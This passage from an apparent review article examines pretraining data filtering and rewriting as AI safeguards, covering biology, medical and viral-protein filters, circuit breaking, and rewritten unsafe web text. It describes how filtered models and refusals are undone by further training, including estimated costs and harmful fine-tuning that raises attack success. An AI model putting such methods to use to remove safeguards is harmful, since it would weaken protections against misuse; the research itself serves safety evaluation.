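Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weakly filtered model had a higher average score than the unfiltered model, mostly because it scored 54% on a reading test called LAMBADA, where the unfiltered model scored 47%. This is probably not a benefit of filtering, because the study elsewhere reports a score of 52% for the unfiltered model on the same test.

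O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models did badly only because the filter had removed examples of exam questions. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, with anything on the blocklist removed. Both models gained about two points on the stricter test, but the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so the weakly filtered model did worse because it knew less about the subject, not because the question format was unfamiliar.

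A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model scored low to begin with. The researchers had a limited budget and trained it only until it passed 50% on the ordinary test. It got 36% on the separately scored answers, while other open-weight models of about the same size got up to 50%. Reducing a score from 36% to 25% is a smaller achievement than reducing it from 50% would be, and a stronger model might also infer more of the missing biology from the remaining material.

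### Safeguards added after training

Developers usually try to suppress dangerous knowledge after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with *circuit breaking*, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without an extra step intended to make it harder to undo.

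Before anyone tampered with the models, neither approach was clearly better. Both did little damage to general abilities. Circuit breaking produced lower scores on the stricter multiple-choice test, while filtering did so on the separately scored answers. Circuit breaking worked better when the prompt included sample questions with their answers, and filtering worked better on average against strings of characters that a program had optimised to draw out correct answers.

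On these results, a company that keeps its model on its own servers would therefore gain little from filtering alone. It would also have to choose the filter before pretraining, whereas it can apply circuit breaking to a finished model. Filtering is mainly an advantage when someone else can change the model's parameters.

Earlier research had given reasons to distrust safeguards that developers add later. Deeb and Roger (2024), in work summarised by MATS, a research training programme, took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on other facts, which nobody could have guessed from the ones used in retraining, so the information must still have been in the parameters. A model trained on filtered data should have much less hidden information to recover, so someone who wants it to know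 a fact generally has to teach it that fact.

### Teaching the knowledge back

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models further on the marked scientific papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The test was demanding because the exam questions came from the same collection of papers. Among the earlier tests of this kind that they could find with full details, the longest ran for 3,000 steps, and most safeguards failed within a few hundred steps.

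Circuit breaking failed quickly here too. After a little retraining, the model again scored as high on proxy knowledge as the unfiltered model. The filtered models learned more slowly and still scored lower after 10,000 steps. Adding falsified biology texts to the training data brought no clear further benefit.

The filtered models also passed a milder test, retraining on unrelated text. Companies often retrain open-weight models on their own documents for ordinary purposes, and this can accidentally undo a safeguard. When the researchers retrained their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge did not rise. Someone with no relevant papers can therefore use this method to recover what circuit breaking had hidden, but not to give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks.

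The public announcement claimed more than these results show. The University of Oxford quoted Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, as saying that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the filtered models did acquire proxy knowledge when the researchers retrained them. According to the blog post, every model's score improved, and the filtered ones ended "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. The study shows the final scores only as points on a graph, so the remaining gap is hard to state exactly. The blog post describes the models more cautiously than the announcement, as tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, because the researchers do not think filtering could withstand unlimited training on good data.

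How much resistance to relearning a study finds depends heavily on what it measures. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for a model with about one billion parameters. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens, 3,000 times as many, without closing the gap between their filtered and unfiltered models.

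The two studies differ in subject and model size, but the difference in what they measured may matter most. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss, which counts every token equally, so a model can improve a great deal by learning the vocabulary and stock phrases of medical papers. It needs to learn far more to answer hundreds of specific questions. The questions are a better guide to the risk of misuse, because a model that has learned only to write like a virologist doesn't harm anyone.

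Researchers also dispute why the filtered models resisted retraining. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that in short retraining runs on the same released models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, although nobody had changed what either model knew at the start. Their runs were much shorter than 10,000 steps, so they do not show how a long attack would end, but they weaken the inference that a model must be slow to retrain because it lacks the information.

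### Could anyone undo the filter for under 100 dollars?

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the times in the original study that a full retraining run of ten thousand steps takes close to ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor. At $5 an hour, that is about $50, and the paper concludes that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. The pretraining runs for the original study, by comparison, came under a computing contract worth $476,000.

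Maiwald and colleagues write that 10,000 steps "recover the lost performance", while O'Brien and colleagues say that the filtered models still trailed. Both could be right if they compare the filtered models with different versions of the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved when the researchers retrained it, so a filtered model could match the unfiltered model's score at release and still trail the retrained version.

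Each comparison suits a different decision. A developer who wants to know what the filter achieves should compare the two models after the same retraining, because an attacker with the unfiltered model could retrain it too. A government that wants to know whether a released model is dangerous should look at how much the filtered model can learn in absolute terms. The graph shows that filtering helps in the first comparison, but it can't show whether the filtered model is dangerous, because WMDP-Bio tests only background knowledge.

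O'Brien and colleagues had never relied on the cost of computing to stop attackers, since a person who can run 100 steps of retraining almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They think the main obstacle is getting good data. Making the WMDP tests and collections cost over $200,000, and they suggest that assembling suitable papers could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. Dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect than these fairly harmless papers. Maiwald and colleagues partly agree. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, and they add that some people would also lack the skill to retrain a model.

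The conference version of the study adds an experiment that supports the argument about data. O'Brien and colleagues took 80,000 of the documents that the filter had removed from the final stage of training, choosing the ones the classifier had rated most suspicious. They retrained one copy of the weakly filtered model on these documents and another on the experts' papers, using 150 million tokens of each. The experts' papers restored clearly more proxy knowledge, especially on the separately scored answers, which suggests that a large amount of roughly relevant text can't replace a well-chosen collection.

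The experiment probably exaggerates the difference, because the exam questions came from the experts' papers. An attacker does not need to pass that exam, and documents that help little with it might still be useful for something else. The researchers also expect the gap would shrink if an attacker had everything the filter removed, not just the top-rated part. They did not publish the removed documents, as a precaution.

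The $200,000 figure needs caution too, because it includes writing exam questions, which an attacker can do without, and work on other subjects such as cybersecurity. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the money paid for expert judgement rather than secret information. If somebody put together an effective collection and shared it, everyone after that would pay little more than the $50 for computing.

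On this evidence, the filter is a real obstacle for a person with little money and no training in biology, who could not tell which papers matter. It would do much less to stop a well-funded group with its own specialists, although such a group may also need the model's help less. O'Brien and colleagues make a similarly limited claim in their blog post, where they hope filtering is enough against people who are short of data. They admit nobody yet understands how the effort spent collecting dangerous texts relates to how well a model learns from them.

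### When the user supplies the text

Even without retraining, a filtered model can get the missing text from a user's prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a different paper from the marked collection. They had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions that non-experts would find hard to answer unaided but trivial with the summary. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. The unfiltered model may have kept a small lead because it could combine the summary with what it already knew.

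Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model often stopped it from answering questions on the forbidden subject even when the answer was in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. Circuit breaking has this effect because it interferes with processing the subject as well as remembering it. The combination also held up better when the prompt contained sample questions and answers. But retraining weakens circuit breaking, and none of the models withstood retraining followed by a test with the summaries supplied.

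The result shows that filtered models can still read about the subject, but not that they could guide anyone through a dangerous project. The questions were easy for anybody with the summary, while a real project would mean finding many sources, judging which to trust and fitting them together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if the information is so easy to find, because the user could find and read it without help. That argument is persuasive for a single clear paragraph but less so for a stack of technical papers the user cannot follow, since explaining difficult text is one of the main uses of language models. Neither the test nor the argument shows how much a filtered model would help a user understand such papers.

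For a company that keeps its model on its own servers, the same weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a filtered model and keep the sensitive biology in a separate database, available to the model only when it is answering a trusted user. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers, while an anonymous user would get answers from a model that had not been trained on the subject. Thomas Bowdler similarly advised families to move *Othello* from the parlour to the cabinet. Keeping a separate database works only if the company chooses its trusted users well, and it is no use for an open-weight model, whose users can supply any text they like.

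## Do finer filters and larger models make removal work better?

O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents, so they removed an entire article about a basketball tournament because COVID-19 had cut the tournament short. A finer filter could have removed the words about the virus and kept the rest. All their models had 6.9 billion parameters. A much larger model might infer the missing subject from the remaining text, or it might fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. Later studies have tried finer filters and a range of model sizes, again using fairly harmless subjects in place of dangerous ones.

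### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford had reason to think a few words could matter. In 2019 Radford and other researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English pages that occasionally quoted a little French, and the model learned some basic French. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard such pages or let the French through.

Medical content is scattered through ordinary text in the same way. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used for training, about 23% of documents contained no medical words, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% contained a little medical content.

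To filter by word, the researchers needed a label for every token. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the mark to suitable neighbouring tokens, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this process on the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, drugs, physiology and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

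They then compared loss masking, which leaves the flagged tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, with *hiding*, which also replaces them with placeholders. If $m_t$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{masking}} = -\sum_{x \in D}\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \qquad L_{\text{hiding}} = -\sum_{x \in D}\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_{<t})$$

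where $\tilde{x}_{<t}$ is the preceding text with placeholders in it. The formulas differ only in what the model reads.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of their filters, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens, using models with 521 million parameters. When both methods reduced medical ability equally, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and measured how well each predicted medical research articles.

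They expressed the results as a ratio of computing:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

Here $C_f$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, and $C_b$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, hiding medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the training compute. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30.

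The ratio makes the difference in ability look bigger than it is. Loss falls very slowly as computing $C$ grows, roughly in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$ for some small $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 would mean one about 19% higher. An attacker can also train the model on medical text directly, so restoring the knowledge wouldn't necessarily take 7,000 times as much computing.

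The figure of 7,000 is also uncertain, and is best read as "thousands". When developers train larger models on proportionally more text, computing grows with about the square of model size, so the 1.8-billion-parameter model used roughly 900 times as much as the 61-million-parameter one. An unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's computing would be smaller than any in that range, so the figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve below its smallest point.

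Tests that require answers are easier to interpret. After training in the question format, the largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

Rathi and Radford also had the models answer health questions that people commonly search for, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The token-filtered models did much worse, but the paper gives two sets of figures. In the main text, their answers are four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct. In the caption to the same results, they are three times less relevant and coherent and "up to" 20 times less correct. The words "up to" may explain why the correctness figures differ, since there were two token-filtered models, but not why the relevance figures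 do.

When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium that makes the toxin. The document-filtered model also mentioned food, but attributed the illness to *Salmonella* and other unrelated germs. The model trained with masking suggested bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with hiding described botulism as a problem of cell division. The other three models lacked the relevant knowledge but still wrote fluently, so they could badly mislead a worried user unless further training taught them to decline such questions.

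### Viruses and protein models

Protein language models allow a cleaner test of removal because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and the model learns by predicting hidden letters. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on nearly 50 million protein sequences.

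They removed four sets of proteins, each containing the one before. The narrowest, proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, made up 0.11% of the sequences. Adding viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi brought the share to 0.26%, and adding all remaining viruses brought it to 0.88%. The broadest set also included proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones, and made up 4.8%.

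The table compares models trained without any viral data with unfiltered models of the same size. The third column covers a harder task, ranking mutations by their effect, and shows how well each model's ranking correlates with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the cost of retraining the most broadly filtered models until they predicted the slowest-recovering viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model did, using the study's price of $4 an hour for a graphics processor.

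| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | under $1 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | about $1 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | $47–79 |

Filtering had a greater effect on viral proteins with each increase in model size, although the changes in the mutation test were too small to distinguish from chance below 650 million parameters. Loss on other proteins barely changed. Removing more sequences also increased the effect, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

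Filtering affected some viruses much more than others, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, retroviruses alone accounted for about 78% of the rise in loss among the families with enough test proteins to compare. At 650 million parameters, the loss on influenza A rose by only 0.008. Filtering did the most damage on viruses that the unfiltered models predicted well, and they predicted retroviruses best. A developer worried about one virus would therefore learn little from the average.

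### Why the gap grows

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They removed papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as Lisp code, from the training data. As the models got larger, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on these subjects but kept up on everything else.

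Their speculative explanation is that a small model improves at any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which a filtered model can still learn from the remaining text. A larger model has already learned most of those features, so more of its improvement comes from facts and terms specific to the subject, which filtering removes from the training text.

The protein results fit this account. From the smallest model size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the models trained without viruses. On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved equally. Filtering works better at scale in the sense that it removes more of what a large model would have learned. But because filtered models also improve with size, a large one may still perform better on the removed subject than a small unfiltered model.

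Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each size and filter, and Roland and colleagues trained only one at each of their two largest sizes, so any single comparison could be inaccurate. But the same trend appeared in medicine, proteins and technical papers, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. None of these models had more than 5 billion parameters, and the trend could stop or reverse in the much larger models that companies sell.

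### How hard is it to put the knowledge back?

Rathi and Radford retrained their filtered models on medical articles until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model had. For comparison, they applied RMU to an unfiltered model. RMU is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce meaningless internal activity in response to a forbidden subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing masking took three times as many, and undoing hiding took 13 times as many. The paper's introduction gives a rounder figure of ten times for the same experiment.

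Document filtering did much better in another comparison. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without its biology articles. Restoring the models' knowledge of biology took 13 million tokens after RMU. After filtering, it took about seven times as many: 85 million, or 92 million if the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The studies differ in subject, model size and training text, so neither the ratio of 1.5 nor the ratio of 7 can be assumed to hold in other cases.

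Maiwald and colleagues retrained the protein models on the viral proteins they had removed, and recovery was cheap at every model size. Retraining even the 3-billion-parameter model took at most 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or about $80, though it slightly worsened performance on other proteins. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding data, but most viral sequences are public. An attacker would therefore not face the search for suitable papers that O'Brien and colleagues consider the main obstacle with language models.

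Some of the lost ability came back without viral data. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap. An unfiltered model with the same extra training still did much better. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues recovered none of the missing knowledge when they retrained filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Training on a closely related task seems to help more than training on unrelated text.

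Two studies differ on whether recovery gets harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford report that larger models need less retraining as a share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues report that larger models need more, and describe their result as contrary to the earlier one. Both results can be right, because the studies divided the amount of retraining by different quantities.

Rathi and Radford gave a model with ten times the parameters about ten times as much pretraining text. If that model needed four times as many tokens to recover, recovery as a share of pretraining would fall to about 40% of what it was for the smaller model. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, so the same fourfold increase would quadruple the share. The total number of tokens determines how much training an attacker must do, and in the protein models that total clearly rose.

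Part of that rise occurs because the 3-billion-parameter model needs 4.1 times as much computing per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing by that factor makes the two recovery ranges overlap, so the number of tokens needed may not have grown between the two largest sizes. Maiwald and colleagues tested the largest model at only four points during retraining, too few to tell whether it did.

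Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same small amount of text, about half a million tokens, and found that this restored less in larger models. They had expected this result because half a million tokens is a smaller fraction of a larger model's original training data. A real attacker can retrain a larger model on more text.

### What filters cut by mistake

A filter's *precision* is the share of flagged items that belong to the forget domain, and its *recall* is the share of the forget domain that it flags. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had high recall but low precision.

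A filter's precision falls when the forbidden subject is rare. If 10,000 of a million web pages concern dangerous biology, a filter that catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 9,800 pages correctly and 19,800 by mistake, a precision of 33%. The same filter would have a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the pages were dangerous.

Precision also depends on whether a filter removes whole documents or individual tokens. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) of 0.94 out of 1 when tested on whole documents. It flagged 18% of the training documents as medical, but by their own labels only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing the documents also removed the non-medical half. Their token classifier made a better filter, even though its F1 score was lower, at 0.89.

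Removing a subject from the training data is most likely to damage a model's harmless knowledge of closely related subjects. When Shilov and colleagues removed only the biology articles from Wikipedia, the model also got worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, although all of those were still in the training set. Biology helps a reader understand medicine, so even a filter that made no mistakes would have caused this loss. Rathi and Radford's token filter reduced the loss but did not eliminate it, and they found that very aggressive filters weakened models in general.

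Older filters, which targeted obscenity and abuse, made mistakes that affected some groups more than others. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a large collection of web text that its makers had filtered with a list of bad words, and found that the list had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The same year Albert Xu and colleagues reported in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that attempts to make models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority groups.

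A word list cannot distinguish an insult from a community's own use of the same word. The archivist at Chicago left LGBTQ terms off a list of red flags partly because people have reclaimed them. Filters for dangerous biology could also remove harmless uses of the words they look for. The blocklist used by O'Brien and colleagues includes the HIV drug elvitegravir, so it may have removed pages written for patients. The newer studies measure losses by subject, but not by whose writing was removed.

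### What filters miss

A filter can lose much of its effect if it misses some of the text it is meant to remove. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. When the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the model's Spanish improved quickly. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, so the filter could not remove any forbidden text in that half. Their model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as a model trained on unfiltered data that had completed 85% of its training.

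The main reason to doubt that filtering will keep improving with size is that larger models generally learn more from each example, so they may need fewer missed documents to pick up a subject. Shilov and colleagues cite research on poisoned training data, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. They conclude that larger models will need more accurate filters. The comparison is imperfect, because attackers write poisoned documents to have a strong effect, while a missed virology paper is ordinary text. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with about 11% of their labels, yet the slowdown from filtering still grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters. But they too warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that get through. The protein study doesn't test this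 risk, since its labels came from databases and had few gaps.

Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still make a good filter if its threshold was strict enough to flag anything remotely suspicious, provided the model was large enough to relearn the lost harmless material from what remained. Starting early also matters, since filtering was about ten times less effective when they began it only after 40% of pretraining.

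Shilov and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues, propose instead to train on the forbidden text but confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the developer can then delete or switch off. Once labelled examples have established which parameters hold the subject, unlabelled examples tend to change the same ones. In the Spanish experiment, a model that was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about one million. In the test with half the labels missing, the method of Roland and colleagues reduced the 85% figure to 60%. Shilov and colleagues' version slowed general learning by 5% or 6%. Neither team has tested its method on a model as large as those in commercial use.

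### What developers disclose

Most leading developers say they filter pretraining data for safety. Rathi and Radford cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Shilov and colleagues add Anthropic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey from August, notes that model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, often omit how much data the filter removed and how much computing power it used. Without those figures, outsiders can't compare one company's filter with another's.

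The method doesn't make disclosure difficult. O'Brien and colleagues published the share of documents they removed at each stage, a sample of the blocklist and the computing time for the filtering, which was a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. A company might reasonably keep the blocklist private, since it is partly a guide to what to look for, but the percentages don't reveal that information.

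The fullest account from a large company is Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the text and one without. Filtering lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points the unfiltered model had scored above chance. The post correctly reports this as a 33% reduction, but that sounds larger than three percentage points. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

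Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing what to remove. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, while a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Only the small model was practical to run on the whole training set, so they tried having Claude recheck what it flagged. With that second check, filtering slightly *raised* the score on hazardous questions. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. Rathi and Radford found that better token classifiers did make better filters, but they confirmed this by training models on the filtered text. A developer therefore can't show that a filter works by reporting only the classifier's accuracy.

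The post describes an experiment on a "medium" model and does not connect the filter to any named version of Claude. Chen and colleagues did not try to retrain the filtered model, and they list that as future work. Not testing retraining matters less for a company that keeps its models on its own servers than for an open-weight developer.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the makers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The makers of the protein model ESM3 left a large set of viral proteins out of its open version, and reported that it became much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins and hardly worse elsewhere. Another team later retrained Evo 2 on some of the missing viral genomes, which improved several of its abilities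 with viruses. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the filter's effect they had undone.

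## What does a model learn when harmful text is rewritten?

Rewriting is meant to save the harmless facts that filters discard along with the harmful ones. In April 2025, Maini and colleagues published the largest attempt so far, about 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text.

### Scoring the web from 0 to 5

To decide which pages to rewrite, the researchers had a language model score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) using a written rubric. They used those scores to choose two classifiers that needed less compute than the language model, and scored the rest with them. They gave each page the higher of its two scores so that they would miss few harmful pages.

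The rubric is strict enough that even "damn" and "hell", which Ballantine cut from the school edition of *Fahrenheit 451*, score 1. A brief mention of political or religious beliefs can score 2, and stereotypes about social groups score 3. Slurs score 4, as does detailed medical advice that could lead to harm, which probably includes Beeton's teething remedy. Threats, instructions for crimes and other people's private details score 5.

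Some of the classifiers the researchers tried were stricter still. One gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, which opened with a joke about the sun, because of "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The researchers rejected that classifier, but the pair they chose also gave points to many safe pages. Such mistakes do less harm in rewriting than in filtering, because the model still gets some version of the page.

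### The lynching postcard

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, rewrite the pages with scores of 1 to 3. They asked for a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a talk between friends or another format, nearly always for middle-school pupils. The model had to keep all the main ideas, explain why the sensitive ones were sensitive, and make every sentence safe even when quoted alone. Early versions of the instructions produced bland summaries that skipped important details. The researchers got better results when they asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud.

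Maini and colleagues print one page before and after rewriting. The original shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to its caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States.

In the new version, a child tells a parent about an old postcard of "some people hanging from trees". The parent calls it a difficult and sad picture from a time when some people "did very hurtful things to others", and says these acts were called lynchings. When the child asks why people did this, the parent says the issue is complex but often has to do with racism and a lack of understanding and respect.

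The paper prints only the opening of this conversation, which leaves out the city, the year, the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. The worst omission is the souvenirs, because a popular trade in such postcards shows that many ordinary people were not ashamed of the killings. "Some people a long time ago" suggests only a few wrongdoers. The trees are invented, since the caption does not mention what the victims were hanging from. Later lines may restore some of the missing facts, but they are unlikely to correct the mention of trees.

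The rewritten postcard adds a moral judgement that the original caption lacks. A model that trains on the original learns that lynching postcards sold well, but doesn't learn from that page that lynching was wrong. The Munich editors of *Mein Kampf* dealt with a similar problem by keeping Hitler's words and surrounding them with facts. The rewritten postcard leaves out the facts, although nothing about Duluth or 1920 is dangerous. A better rewrite could have included both the facts and the judgement, perhaps by addressing adults instead of twelve-year-olds.

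### Refusals and moral lessons

Maini and colleagues turned each page with a score of 4 or 5 into a dialogue rather than a gentle explanation. In the dialogue, an assistant refuses a request based on the page and, where possible, suggests an alternative. For variety, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher.

To produce the moral lessons, they then had a language model turn the dialogues into short articles like those on an ethics website. Because the articles come from the dialogues, a fact on the original page reaches them only if both rewrites keep it, and the language model was told to focus the articles on the ethical principle rather than the particular request. Beeton's remedy might become an article on the dangers of unqualified medical advice. A model trained on that article would have a reason to refuse to prescribe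 for a baby, but might never learn that mercury is a poison.

### How much did each step help?

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text to find out which parts of the method mattered. All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. To see whether the refusals would survive harmless fine-tuning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then tested it on harmful requests.

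In the table, each row from the third onward adds something to the mixture in the row above. The last two columns show results on general tests, including TriviaQA, which covers facts such as names and places. The paper gives no results on these tests for the fourth mixture.

| Training text | Attack success after mathematics | Average of nine general tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
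| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | – | – |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, which the researchers attribute to the model never having seen unsafe text. But their rubric makes this a very strict filter that removes pages containing mild swearing or touching on politics, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed a single scientific subject.

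Adding moral education lessons lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten pages. These figures don't support Maini and colleagues' claim that moral education "brings the largest gain". They can't be used to rank the methods either, because each drop depends on what was already in the mixture. The lessons were added last, after the model had already learned much of the same material from the refusal dialogues. Adding them first might have produced a larger drop.

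Separating the effects would require training a model with each method alone. The most useful missing comparison is a model trained on raw web text with the refusals and lessons added. Without it, nobody can tell whether the developer needed to remove the original harmful pages. Together, the methods roughly halved the attack success rate, from 38.8% to 20.0%. The paper's headline figure of 8.4% also depends on harmfulness tags and a special way of generating text.

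Better refusals would be less useful if the model also refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. Maini and colleagues tested for this with 300 such requests. They mention a modest increase in needless refusals in their introduction, but report no apparent drawback in their results section.

### Does the effect last?

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested the finished model released by Maini and colleagues, which had also been trained on tagged text. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised its attack success rate only from 0.16% to 0.80%. The same fine-tuning raised the rate from 2.58% to 14.16% in SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size and design that had been given the same safety post-training.

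The released model was also much less capable than SmolLM2. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while SmolLM2 scored 49.6%. Shang and colleagues suggest that making the model safer may have made it less capable. But the model that Maini and colleagues trained on raw web text scored only 27.4%, so rewriting is very unlikely to be the main cause. SmolLM2 probably scored higher because it had much more training. Since the two models differ in more than the rewritten text, SmolLM2 is also an imperfect comparison for safety.

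Fine-tuning on harmful examples weakened the released model's refusals more than fine-tuning on mathematics did. When Shang and colleagues replaced 40% of the mathematics problems with harmful questions and answers, the model gave unsafe answers to 40.8% of their test questions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, fine-tuned the same model on harmful examples and got an attack success rate above 75%. The training therefore seems to protect well against a company accidentally weakening its model's refusals, but poorly against somebody deliberately removing them.

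Other developers may be able to get some of the benefit without repeating the pretraining. Shang and colleagues had standard models write answers to prompts from the rewritten data and trained them to match the released model's predictions at each token. After fine-tuning on mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had an attack success rate of 11.9%, compared with 16.7% for one given ordinary safety training.

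### When should the rewritten text appear?

Maini and colleagues used the rewritten material from the beginning of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether starting later would work better. They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, this time on 600 billion tokens each. One model's training data included the rewritten pages and refusals from the start. Two others trained only on safe pages until the rewritten pages and refusals were added, after 20% of pretraining for one and 60% for the other. A fourth model trained only on safe pages throughout.

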